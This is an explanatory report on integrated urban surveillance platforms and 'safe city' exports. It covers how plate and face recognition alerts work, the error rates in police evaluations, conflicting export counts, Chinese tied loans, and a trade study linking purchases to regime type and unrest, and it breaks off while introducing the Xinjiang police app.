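# Integrated urban AI platforms and state surveillance: safe city exports, language-model agents and controls

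## How an integrated urban surveillance platform works

An integrated urban surveillance platform is software that joins many sensors and government databases so that one operator can search, track and receive alerts across all of them. Police forces run these platforms from a command centre, where staff receive feeds and alerts and dispatch officers. Most of the sensors are cameras. Some read number plates, and some supply images to software that compares passers-by with a watch list, the faces or plates that operators have told the system to look for. The databases hold ordinary government records, such as arrests, warrants and vehicle registrations.

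Several Chinese companies sell the platform as a turnkey system, ready to run, with equipment, software, installation, training and often a loan in one contract. The telecommunications company Huawei calls its version a "safe city", and people now use the name for similar systems in general. American and Japanese firms sell comparable products. Buyers mostly say they want less crime and faster emergency response, while critics point to places where police used the equipment against political opponents. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020) notes in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that one system can make a city safer in general and also help its government repress particular groups.

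### What counts as a platform

In her dataset of Chinese exports, Greitens counted a system as a platform only if its software integrated and analysed data from a wide range of sources and supported at least one command centre. The sources could be criminal records, other government databases, networked cameras, or face and number-plate recognition, for example. Under this definition, a small camera network connected to arrest files counts as a platform, but a thousand cameras that each record to a separate box do not.

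The Washington think tank CSIS set a lower threshold than Greitens. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) counts an agreement if it refers to a "Safe City" or includes at least one of the security products in Huawei's own descriptions. These include command centres and face recognition, but also plain CCTV cameras and detectors for abandoned objects. A camera-only deal could therefore count for CSIS but not for Greitens, which is one reason totals of exported systems disagree.

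CSIS also left out smart city work on traffic congestion, energy use, public Wi-Fi or online government services, unless it came with a security product. This boundary depends more on purpose than on equipment. A camera that measures the queue at a junction may also record the cars' number plates, and a traffic project becomes a policing platform once the police can query it.

Platforms usually include technology from more than one company. According to Greitens, one firm provides the core and others add extensions or components, sometimes with Chinese and Western technology in different layers of the same city's system.

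### One number plate through one day

New York has the best public description of a working platform, because city law requires the police to publish one. Route Fifty's *NYPD, Microsoft unveil all-seeing downtown surveillance system* (2012) covered the launch of the Domain Awareness System, which the New York City Police Department (NYPD) designed jointly with Microsoft. The current account, *Domain Awareness System* (2026), is the NYPD's own, so it is good evidence of which functions exist but weaker evidence of how officers use them. The car, city and timetable in the example that follows are invented, but the functions come mostly from New York.

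At 07:42 the car passes a plate reader at the end of its owner's street. The reader is a camera with a processor that converts the picture of the plate into text and stores the text with the date, time and place. Any stand-alone reader would produce the same record, so integration has added nothing yet.

The line then travels over a network. In Dubai, where the police chose Huawei's platform, the links include wired and wireless networks, microwave and 4G, and carry data in real time to cloud data centres, according to RTInsights' *Huawei Safe City Platform Aims to Reduce Dubai Crime*. The network determines which owners' cameras feed the platform. At 08:05 the invented car crosses a bridge where the roads agency owns the reader, and at 08:20 it enters a private car park. With separate systems, those are three logs with three owners, and a detective has to ask each of them. On a platform,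 all three lines reach one store within seconds. New York already does this with video from private owners, who give the police access to cameras that face public space. Each owner's representative can view only that owner's feeds.

Sorting the combined records by number plate shows the three places where the car was seen that morning, in order, though nobody followed it or had any reason to. The retention period determines how far back such routes can be reconstructed. *Safe City Solution*, a brochure from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, advertises searches by number plate, vehicle type, colour, position and time, and a fall in search time from five hours to five seconds. That is a sales figure, but a reduction is plausible because searching text is far faster than watching video.

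Vehicle plates are recognised at the roadside, but ordinary cameras produce only pictures. According to *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024), China's Skynet network of some 20 million cameras is of little use unless something monitors the footage. Recognition software does this by reducing video to entries that a computer can sort, such as a face, a coat colour or a type of vehicle. The software can run outside the platform. The NYPD says that the New York system does not read plates, detect gunshots or analyse faces; other systems do that work, and the platform gathers some of the results. Officers can, however, download an arrest photograph from the platform and submit it to a separate face search. The department also deleted an earlier statement that the platform uses no artificial intelligence, after public comments pointed out that the term has no standard definition.

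An officer who searches for a license plate can reach records about a person as well as a car. New York's platform shows a person's arrest and warrant history together with possible associated vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and other people. Separate systems can hold the same information, but an officer would need to know which ones to search and have access to each. Joining the systems also weakens the limits on access between them. Officers cannot open the department's database of alleged gang members through the platform, but if they look up someone who is in it, the result shows that the person is listed and names the group.

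At 12:40 a detective adds the plate to a watch list. The car passes another reader at 13:02, and the platform raises an alert. One entry covers every reader in the city, whereas separate systems would need one entry each. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, reports that the police commissioner announced a "Domain Awareness System 2.0" this February, which sends real-time plate alerts and drone footage to officers in the field. An alert then no longer has to pass through the command centre before officers are dispatched.

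Two minutes after passing a plate reader, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is more than a kilometre and a half away, so a single reader shows a patrol only where the car was. A connected network gives each later sighting, and a supervisor can open a live camera on the road ahead. Atlas of Surveillance's *New York City Police Department* reports that about 500 plate readers feed the New York system.

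Three weeks later, somebody runs a search that nobody had in mind when the cars were logged. The software finds cars that stood near two burglaries in the same way as it finds cars that stood near an opposition party's meeting, so a system bought for one purpose can be used for another without new equipment, which is known as repurposing. In New York, the barrier is a rule that only the Intelligence Division may investigate political activity. The NYPD also holds that searches need no court authorisation, because the platform merely centralises information that the police obtained lawfully. The weak point in that argument is that the platform also reveals the car's route, which none of the three original logs contained.

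### How a face search works

A license plate is a string of characters, so once a camera has read it correctly, software can check whether it exactly matches an entry on the watch list. Face recognition does not produce such a definite result. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the procedure step by step. Software finds a face in the video, follows it from frame to frame and extracts a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It compares the template with that of every person on the list, which is why engineers call this a one-to-many search, and returns a ranking of candidates, each with a similarity score.

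The next step depends on the match threshold, the score at which the system treats two images as the same person. Without a threshold, the system always returns its best candidates for a human to review. Grother calls this "investigation" and contrasts it with "lights out" identification, in which the system automatically treats a score above the threshold as a match. Investigation suits a detective with one photograph, but live search needs a threshold because a street camera that returned its eight best candidates for every pedestrian would overwhelm its operators.

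An example from Hom and colleagues shows why the alert threshold matters. The software loses track of a woman, Marcia, and finds her again during one clip, so it runs three searches to identify her. The best search gives Marcia a score of 4.498, but a poorer one ranks Mary first, with 3.142. A threshold of 4.0 accepts Marcia and rejects Mary. At 3.0, the system would also have raised an alert for Mary, who was not there.

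No threshold eliminates both false matches and missed matches, because the scores of right and wrong matches overlap. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) measured this overlap for the British police. One test searched for the people in officers' phone photographs among about 178,000 faces. The correct person ranked first every time, but in five searches the correct match scored only between 0.55 and 0.64, mostly because of reflections in glasses. The highest score for a wrong match in the whole set, excluding identical twins, was 0.653.

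To test live search, Mansfield had about 400 actors and police cadets walk through the crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and compared the video with the same large list. At each threshold, the test included about 4,000 passes by people on the list and 4,000 by people who were not. The false match rate, which British police documents call the false alert rate, is the share of passes by people not on the list that set off an alert.

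- At a threshold of 0.64 the software caught 79% of listed people and raised no false alerts.
- At 0.60, the default, it caught 85% and raised ten.
- At 0.56 it caught 94%, and the false match rate reached 1.15%, or about 46 false alerts.

A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. At 0.64, there were no false alerts in 4,000 passes, but they could still occur too rarely to show up in a test of that size. Mansfield estimates that the false alert rate for a list of 10,000 faces is below 1 in 25,000.

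With most algorithms, a longer list also produces more false matches. NIST explains that these algorithms carry out a one-to-many search as a long series of one-to-one comparisons, each of which can go wrong. If *p* is the chance that one comparison produces a false match and *N* is the number of faces on the list, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* when *N* × *p* is small. Doubling the list then roughly doubles the false match rate. A significant minority of algorithms work differently and do not follow this formula. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a newer product on the same video, applies the proportional rule. It gives 1 false alert in 5,700 passes for a list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800, with 89% of listed people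 caught in both cases.

### How many of the alerts are right

Even these low error rates produce many false alerts across a whole city. As a hypothetical example, if a city's cameras record 1,000,000 face passes a day and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, the system produces about 100 false alerts a day. If 20 people on the watch list also walk past that day and the system catches 18, operators receive about 118 alerts, of which only 18, or about 15%, are correct. An officer who trusts a single alert will therefore usually be wrong, even though the system caught 90% of the listed people who passed.

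The table changes one setting at a time. All its figures are invented.

| Setting | False match rate | Listed people passing | Caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Looser threshold | 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 19 | 500 | 4% |
| List ten times longer, added people live elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
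| List ten times longer, added people live in the city | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |

The stricter threshold misses two more of the listed people but produces 90 fewer false alerts. The effect of lengthening the list depends on who is added. If the new people are on the city's streets as often as those already listed, true and false alerts grow in proportion and the share that are true stays at 15%, though an alert now arrives about every 73 seconds. If police add a national list of people who mostly live elsewhere, that share falls sharply.

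The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), official guidance in Britain, suggests a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. That rate would allow up to 20 false alerts from a police van that scans 20,000 faces in an afternoon, which is tolerable. For a system that makes a million scans a day, it would allow up to 1,000 false alerts a day.

London's figures are far better than the invented ones. According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force sets the threshold at 0.64 and uses lists of mostly 17,000 to 19,000 faces. At one event on 30 and 31 August, its cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts, one of them false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one false alert and no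 correct ones. The false match rate was about the same as at the August event, but the trial found nobody on the list. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the numbers come from the police. The gap is most likely because many people on the list went to the August event and few, if any, went through the stations.

Neither record includes the number of misses, because nobody knows which listed people walked by undetected. The College of Policing's solution is to add known people, such as officers, to a test list and count how often the system finds them.

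A city also cannot assume that the results from London's vans will hold for every pole-mounted camera. The vans work at places the police have chosen, with cameras set up to capture faces. Mansfield found that when heat disabled the cameras in Cardiff, a hastily installed replacement captured smaller and less frontal faces and caught significantly fewer people until a change of settings restored performance. On the busiest London day, the system caught 77% of people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of taller people, presumably because the crowd hid shorter people from the camera. The software has improved greatly. According to Hom and colleagues, the lowest miss rate on NIST's public-space footage fell from 26% in 2015 to 1% in 2024, but the best algorithm still missed 20% on news footage, where many faces were turned from the camera.

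False alerts also fall unevenly on people. Both false alerts at the 0.62 threshold in Mansfield's test came from one person, who would presumably trigger another each time they walked past the camera. At 0.56, 33 people had false alerts and 22 of them were Black, although Black participants made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60 and above, the numbers were too small to show a significant difference. A police force that lowers the threshold to catch more suspects can therefore also put a larger share of the errors on Black people. In London's live deployments, eight of ten false alerts concerned Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, though the force said the sample was very small. Laboratory tests of searches in Britain's national police database showed larger gaps, with false match rates of 5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white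 subjects, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

### The main product families

Huawei's safe city is the most widely sold of these products, and it covers the whole path of the invented car. *Huawei – Safe City*, by the Hungarian planning institute Lechner Központ, lists its parts as network, video cloud, management platform, video search, information security, command centre, police radio and alarms. Huawei markets the command centre as the "brain" of a city and also uses the term C4ISR in its marketing, a military abbreviation for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. According to Greitens, the system that the Philippine government agreed on with Huawei and a Chinese construction company in 2018 was planned to have 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking the police, the interior department, the emergency number, and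 the fire and prison agencies.

Western police platforms tend to grow around an existing police force and its records. New York's is the leading example, although its maker is less clear than the launch suggested. The NYPD now names Vexcel Corporation as the manufacturer, while S.T.O.P. still describes a partnership with Microsoft. Other platforms are closer to off-the-shelf products. Motorola Solutions, the American police radio company, advertises a state command centre with video from body-worn, mobile and fixed cameras, face and plate recognition, access to criminal records in the field, and automatic streaming when the software detects an anomaly. These advertised features differ little from Huawei's.

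The Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba introduced City Brain in Hangzhou in 2016 as a smart city system rather than a safe city one. It first used camera data to time traffic lights, and Alibaba later extended it to other city services. It is best understood as cloud software that pools and analyses a city's data, with policing as one of several possible uses. Liyanage, by contrast, treats City Brain as the governing system of an all-encompassing smart city built for precise social control. Her evidence on the technology comes largely from the companies' own websites, trade exhibitions and research papers. These sources show more about what the software could do than about how any given city uses it. Under CSIS's rule, a City Brain that only timed traffic lights would not count as a surveillance system, but it would once the city added number plate recognition for the police.

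## How many systems have been exported, and which governments buy them

Customs statistics have no code for surveillance AI or integrated platforms, so they don't show how many systems have been exported. Every total comes either from researchers who collect announcements or from the companies that sell the systems. The best-known totals differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

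CSIS found 73 agreements for Huawei safe city products in 52 countries. Greitens found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries. Huawei wrote in its 2018 annual report that its safe city products served over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals in what they call surveillance AI, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments have spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance technology, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026).

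| Count | Unit | Sellers covered | Sources | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Agreement, including memoranda of understanding | Huawei | Open sources in English and Chinese, to September 2019 | Other sellers; agreements that came to nothing |
| Greitens | Country with at least one platform | Chinese companies | Company, government and media reports in four languages, 2008–2019 | How many systems each country has |
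| Huawei | City "served" | Huawei | The company's own records | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Beraja and colleagues | Announced deal with a public or private buyer | Firms in 36 countries | Company websites and news, 2008–2021 | Unannounced deals; the size of each deal |
| Institute of Development Studies, in IPS | US dollars | Mostly Chinese companies | Public accounts and other reports | Secret spending; two countries with no figures |

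CSIS counted fewer countries than Greitens despite using a lower threshold, probably because it looked only at Huawei. Greitens also counted platforms from ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and CEIEC, a state-owned defence electronics company that has worked on several systems in Latin America. She searched in French and Spanish as well, which matters for coverage of West Africa and Latin America.

Neither number is a count of working systems. One CSIS agreement can cover a whole country or a single private development, and a memorandum of understanding may never lead to an installation. Greitens counted each country once, however many of its cities bought a platform, and her total is cumulative, so it would still include a country that had switched its system off.

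Huawei's claim to serve 700 cities is even harder to interpret. The number had tripled since the company's 2015 report. When Greitens asked for the list of countries in June 2019, Huawei declined to give it. She suspects that the true number is between Huawei's and the Western researchers', since a seller benefits from looking popular. "Serve" is also vague, and might include a city with only one small Huawei camera network.

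The research counts also share sources. The American group Freedom House discussed 18 countries in 2018, an Australian think tank counted 43 in April 2019, and CSIS counted 52 that autumn. Sales grew over this period, but so did the effort put into finding them. CSIS's sources included the Australian list and an index by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, and Beraja and colleagues started from the bibliography of the same index. An error in the Carnegie material could therefore have reached both datasets, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears. Hicks (2022) notes in *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review for the British government, that none of these figures indicates how buyers use the equipment.

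### Newer counts from Africa

The newest counts cover Africa, and they also disagree. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries that use Chinese-backed systems. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* reports that 16 governments use Huawei surveillance technology. Shinn's *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (2026) cites a count of at least 26 countries, which includes systems that are only planned or have stalled.

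The figure of nine is too low because it leaves out Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria, Senegal, Rwanda and Mozambique. All six are in the Institute of Development Studies report, and Chinese companies supplied every country in that report, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*. Merging the two lists gives sixteen countries. Guinea and Equatorial Guinea, which have both taken Chinese loans for surveillance cameras, bring the total to eighteen, so 26 is plausible if the count includes planned and stalled projects.

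The $2 billion is a minimum for the 11 countries, because the researchers found no figures for two of them and only incomplete figures for the other nine. Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million) make up more than half of the total.

The institute's release describes the Nigerian figure as spending on face recognition and number plate recognition. But AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary that tracks Chinese lending, records a $470 million contract that Nigeria signed with ZTE in August 2010 for a "National Public Security Communication System". The sums are so close that they are probably the same purchase. If so, the largest item in the African total is sixteen years old and paid for a police communications system along with any cameras. For the Mauritian safe city, AidData lists a Chinese loan of $73.7 million, less than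 a sixth of the institute's figure for the country. Both numbers can be right, because the loan covered only part of the contract with Huawei, but the institute's figure must then include a good deal of spending beyond the loan.

Tony Roberts, a co-author of the report, has said the African market could reach $10 billion, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The study covered 11 of Africa's 55 countries, and multiplying its $2 billion figure by five gives the same amount. That calculation assumes the other 44 countries spend as much on average as the 11, which include the largest known buyers. Some of the 44 surely spend much less.

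### How the tied loans work

Many of these governments borrowed the money from a Chinese state bank, usually the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank). According to FES, a German political foundation, China Eximbank makes concessional loans in renminbi as an official lender to poorer countries. It also makes preferential buyer's credits in dollars as an export credit agency, which helps its own country's firms sell abroad.

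A buyer's credit is a loan to the exporter's customer. The German campaign group Urgewald says that China Development Bank, China's other large state lender, requires borrowers to spend the money on goods and services from Chinese companies. The loan covers up to 85% of the cost, according to the group, and the borrower pays the rest.

Nigeria's purchase followed the same pattern, with a loan from China Eximbank. In December 2010, four months after signing with ZTE, the government signed a loan agreement for $399.5 million, 85% of the price, and agreed to pay the other $70.5 million itself. The loan runs for 20 years at 2.5% interest, with a seven-year grace period during which Nigeria pays only interest. If Nigeria had drawn the full loan at once, the interest would have been about $10 million a year until the end of 2017. A minister could therefore announce a $470 million system while the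 government paid $70.5 million up front and a small amount of interest each year, with principal repayments starting only after two more elections. AidData puts the loan's grant element at 52%, meaning the repayments, discounted at a market-like rate, are worth a little under half of the amount lent.

Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical package, in which China Eximbank lends $250 million on condition that the buyer takes cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. A government offered such a loan cannot spend it on a Motorola system. It is therefore comparing a Chinese platform on cheap 20-year credit with a Western one for which it has to find other finance, and the Western product would need to be far cheaper or far better to win.

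Other loans vary the recipe:

- Tajikistan borrowed $20.9 million in 2013 for its safe city through both of the bank's channels. The concessional part carried 1.5% interest and eleven years' grace, and the buyer's credit carried 2% and nine years, according to AidData.
- Mongolia drew $28.3 million for cameras from a $1 billion credit line that it had already agreed for various projects. AidData notes that every project on the line carried identical terms, so no lender had to judge the cameras as a separate risk.
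- In Mauritius, the project began with an unsolicited bid to the government. The state-linked company Mauritius Telecom took the loan, and the government guaranteed it.

CSIS expects high replacement costs to lock buyers in. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the African report, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that the loans make projects affordable at first but leave governments dependent on outside vendors for maintenance and upgrades.

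Export banks commonly tie finance to national suppliers, and China did not start the practice. The American export bank, EXIM, may support up to 85% of the value of a contract in ten favoured sectors if at least 51% of the content is American. South Korea's export bank agreed in 2016 to lend Zambia $41.5 million over 25 years for cameras in Lusaka, according to TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016). The Chinese offer stands out for its scale and for the number of firms ready to deliver the whole package. A cheap loan also does not amount to coercion. Hicks found no reports of the Chinese state pressing developing countries to buy surveillance technology, and some anecdotal reports of officials saying they had felt no pressure.

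Loan records are also incomplete. They leave out every system that a government bought with its own money, and they miss some loans. AidData found a China Development Bank loan for video surveillance in Equatorial Guinea that two other well-known databases of Chinese lending had missed.

### A study of 1,636 deals

Beraja and colleagues used statistical methods to try to determine whether China sells surveillance technology differently from other countries, or to different buyers. Counts and loan files cannot establish either.

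The research team began with the 1,300 items in the Carnegie bibliography and confirmed that 313 described a real deal. They then searched the websites of every company in the index, and news about those companies, and found 15,351 more sources. Because Carnegie's interest in "surveillance states" could have skewed the sample, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and research assistants checked the entries by hand. To test what the software missed, the team read all 206 Google sources it had rejected and found two real deals.

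The resulting category is much wider than safe cities. It includes a Huawei safe city in Laos, but also security equipment from the German firm Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets. It covers private buyers as well as governments. Of the deals the team labelled "smart city", China made 158 and Germany came second with 124.

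On these figures China is the largest exporter, with about 15% of all deals. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and American firms to 57; the rest of the analysis is limited to these 100 economies. Beraja and colleagues know the contract value for only about 5% of deals, and there the medians are almost the same, $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the others. In most of the analysis they consider only whether a pair of countries traded at all, not the size of the deals.

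A long list of customers proves little in itself, because China exports a great deal of everything. The study therefore compares surveillance AI with 16 categories of customs goods associated with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For every exporter, importer and technology, it estimates

trade = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·AI + β₃·(China × AI) + controls,

where "trade" is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to that importer and 0 if it did not. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient that matters is β₃. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China sells robots to 90% of its possible partners and surveillance AI to 80%, while the average other exporter sells robots to 40% and surveillance AI to 5%. China's gap is 10 percentage points, everyone else's is 35, and β₃ is the difference, 25 points.

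The study estimates β₃ at 0.474, or about 47 percentage points. The standard error is 0.030, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. For smart city deals alone, β₃ is 0.383. When the researchers repeated the estimate with each other exporter in China's place, the United States came second, more than 10 percentage points behind China. The paper calls this China's comparative advantage, meaning that China sells an unusually large amount of surveillance AI relative to its other exports.

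One weakness of the comparison is that the robot data come from customs records, while the AI deals come from press releases and news. If Chinese firms publicize their foreign sales more than the average exporter does, part of β₃ reflects that publicity. The researchers also considered whether American firms keep quiet about sales to autocracies. They removed the United States from the comparison and got almost the same result, 0.494, but this does not address publicity by Chinese firms.

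Beraja and colleagues offer two supply-side explanations for the advantage. The Chinese government subsidises AI firms and helps them recruit. Chinese police forces also buy a lot of face recognition software, partly to suppress unrest, and the contracts give firms access to government data, such as street video, for training their software. The same team found earlier that firms that won such contracts became more likely to export.

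### Do autocracies buy more?

The researchers sorted buyers by their Polity score, a standard rating that runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. They classed countries scoring 7 or higher as mature democracies and grouped the rest together as autocracies and weak democracies.

In raw averages, mature democracies each made 18.2 surveillance AI purchases between 2008 and 2021, and other countries made 8.5. Richer countries buy more of this technology. However, mature democracies bought less often from China, an average of 1.6 times compared with 2.2 for other countries. They bought more often from the United States, an average of 2.4 times compared with 0.8.

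To account for buyers' wealth and general trade, the study looked only at Chinese exports and compared the gap between surveillance AI and other frontier goods in the two groups of buyers. After controlling for its other frontier exports, the buyer's GDP and distance, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy (coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the tilt is probably real but its size is poorly known. Adding controls for legal system and religion barely changes the estimate (0.223) but raises the standard error to 0.121, and the interval then just includes zero. China showed no such tilt in any of the other frontier technologies.

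The coefficient for the United States is −0.015 (standard error 0.077), which shows no tilt. The researchers also put both exporters in one regression and found a difference of 0.324 between their coefficients (standard error 0.103). This is the firmest evidence that the two countries' customers differ.

The difference between the two exporters existed before American companies announced bans on some sales. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have done so, the first in 2018. When the researchers reran the analysis on deals up to 2017, the American coefficient was −0.230, a clear lean towards mature democracies. The Chinese tilt was smaller than in the full data, at 0.166, and with a standard error of 0.099 it was no longer clearly distinct from zero.

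Cheap loans could also explain the tilt toward autocracies, if China lends more to them. Beraja and colleagues added total Chinese aid to the regression and found no link between aid and surveillance AI purchases (0.004, standard error 0.049), while the tilt stayed at 0.218. This is weak evidence against tied loans, because the variable measures everything China gave or lent to a country and would barely change if a government borrowed only for its cameras. Using only Chinese financial funding raised the estimate to 0.036 (standard error 0.021), which weakly suggests a link. Testing for tied loans would require data on whether each contract came with credit.

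### Unrest and elections

If governments buy this technology to control protest, we would expect them to buy more of it when people protest. The study measured unrest using GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. Its broad measure includes protests, fights and mass violence, but also investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval.

The researchers compared years of more and less unrest within each autocracy or weak democracy, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a surveillance AI purchase from China in the same year rose by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 4.1), or by 9.7 points (standard error 4.8) with controls for trade, GDP and each country's own trend. There was no clear rise two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. The rise for smart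 city deals was smaller, at 4 to 6 points.

Several comparisons support the interpretation that these governments bought surveillance AI to control their populations. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. In such years, autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese arms but not more of other Chinese frontier goods. Chinese investment in construction did not change either, so the pattern does not simply follow Chinese business activity.

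The paper calls this suggestive of a causal effect, which may be too strong. The data on both unrest and deals come from news reports, so more press attention to a country in a given year could increase the recorded number of each. The comparison with other frontier goods cannot rule this out, because those figures come from customs data. The absence of a rise among mature democracies is evidence against it. The paper reports no clear link between unrest and purchases from the United States. Its estimates for those purchases, at 11 to 24 points, are larger than the Chinese ones, but their standard errors of about 14 to 15 points make them too imprecise to show whether a link exists.

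Safe city systems can take years to complete. Côte d'Ivoire signed its loan for a Huawei video surveillance platform in June 2016, and the project finished in February 2021, according to AidData. A government that orders such a system during protests will usually have to face those protests without it, so the purchase makes more sense as preparation for later protests or as a way to show that the government is acting.

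In the last part of the study, the researchers built an index of how free and fair each country's elections were, using questions such as whether opposition leaders could run and whether the government harassed them. They compared the change in the index, from before the exports began to about 2020, with the number of Chinese surveillance AI purchases in years of high unrest. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more of these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index, with a standard error of 0.209. This is a large fall, as the index typically varies by about 0.6 between such countries. Mature democracies showed no decline.

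Beraja and colleagues suggest that the camera purchases and the decline in elections may both result from a government's move towards tighter control, and they do not claim that the cameras damaged the elections. A ruler who wants to hold on to power, for example, might buy surveillance equipment and also bar opponents from the ballot. Two further results support this caution. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar fall of 0.671, though this estimate is much noisier, with a standard error of 0.360. If the link were due to something peculiar to Chinese technology, it should not appear for purchases from the United States. For smart city deals alone, the category closest to the platforms described here, the fall was only 0.206, with a standard error of 0.240, so chance could easily explain it.

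The paper also compares how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 that bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest did so, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The gap is suggestive, but one at least as large would arise by chance almost one time in five (Fisher's exact test).

### Crime, strategy and regime type

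Greitens reached an apparently opposite conclusion about buyers. In her data, a country's level of democracy correlated little with whether it adopted Chinese platforms. She found them in France and Germany, in partly free countries such as Uganda and Pakistan, and in Laos and Saudi Arabia. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt them.

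The two results can be reconciled. Greitens recorded whether a country had any Chinese platform, and China sells nearly everywhere. Beraja and colleagues also found that China's deals split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. The tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies appears once the comparison accounts for how these countries tend to be poorer and to import less advanced technology in general. Greitens's result is therefore the better evidence that having a Chinese platform does not mark a country as an autocracy. Among countries of similar size and distance from China, regime type probably does matter, and the trade study is the better evidence for that. Definitions may also explain part of the difference, because the trade data include private buyers and much equipment that Greitens would not call a platform.

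CSIS's figures fall between the two. It found that 71% of Huawei's agreements were in countries that Freedom House rates "partly free" (44%) or "not free" (27%). Freedom House gives one of those two ratings to more than half of all countries, so they are only modestly overrepresented, although observers often cite the 71% figure as evidence of an authoritarian market. Middle-income countries also accounted for 71% of agreements, and CSIS judged that income predicted adoption about as well as the freedom rating did.

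The trade study's main regression controls for the economy, geography, law and religion, but not for crime, which is the most important missing variable. If weak democracies also have more violent crime, some of the 22 points could reflect ordinary demand for policing. The researchers compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of the buying countries and found its coefficient among the largest, although some others, such as a large labour force or high energy production, were also associated with sizeable differences in purchases. But they entered these characteristics one at a time, so the comparison cannot separate the roles of characteristics that occur together.

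Greitens reports the direction of the links between buying these systems and crime and strategic importance, but not their size. The correlation with crime also does not show why governments buy the systems, because a mayor facing many murders and a president facing many protesters may order the same one. Huawei tailors its pitch to buyers' concerns, emphasising extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America and data management in Europe.

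Her account of the buyers does add information missing from national statistics. The first decision often lies with a mayor, a provincial governor or a head of public safety, who has to show results on crime, investment or jobs before the next election. A closed, ready-made system that starts working quickly suits these officials better than an open one that would be easier to adapt later. This incentive exists in democracies as well as autocracies. The trade study found another reason for buying, a shortage of local alternatives, since autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own bought more from China.

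On the supply side, a country's strategic importance could increase exports through loans, diplomatic attention or the presence of Chinese firms that already build its phone networks. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot test with their data whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies. Researchers could separate the explanations with a dataset that recorded each buyer's crime rate, its regime type and the terms of any loan it was offered, but neither study reports such a test.

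## What leaked data and software analysis show the platforms record

Contracts and loan files give the buyer, the seller and sometimes the price, but rarely list what the software stores about people. Researchers have learned most about those records from the software itself. Nearly all of this material comes from inside China, where vendors developed the designs they export. Two finds, a phone app for police in Xinjiang and a dashboard for tracking foreigners in the city of Zhangjiakou, are detailed enough to examine field by field.

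### The Xinjiang police app

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a May 2019 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, gives estimates that the authorities have held up to a million people in "political education" camps. The regional police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from cameras (some with face recognition), checkpoints, visitor registers at housing compounds and "wifi sniffers", devices that log the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials in the field use a phone app to send information to the platform and receive orders from it.

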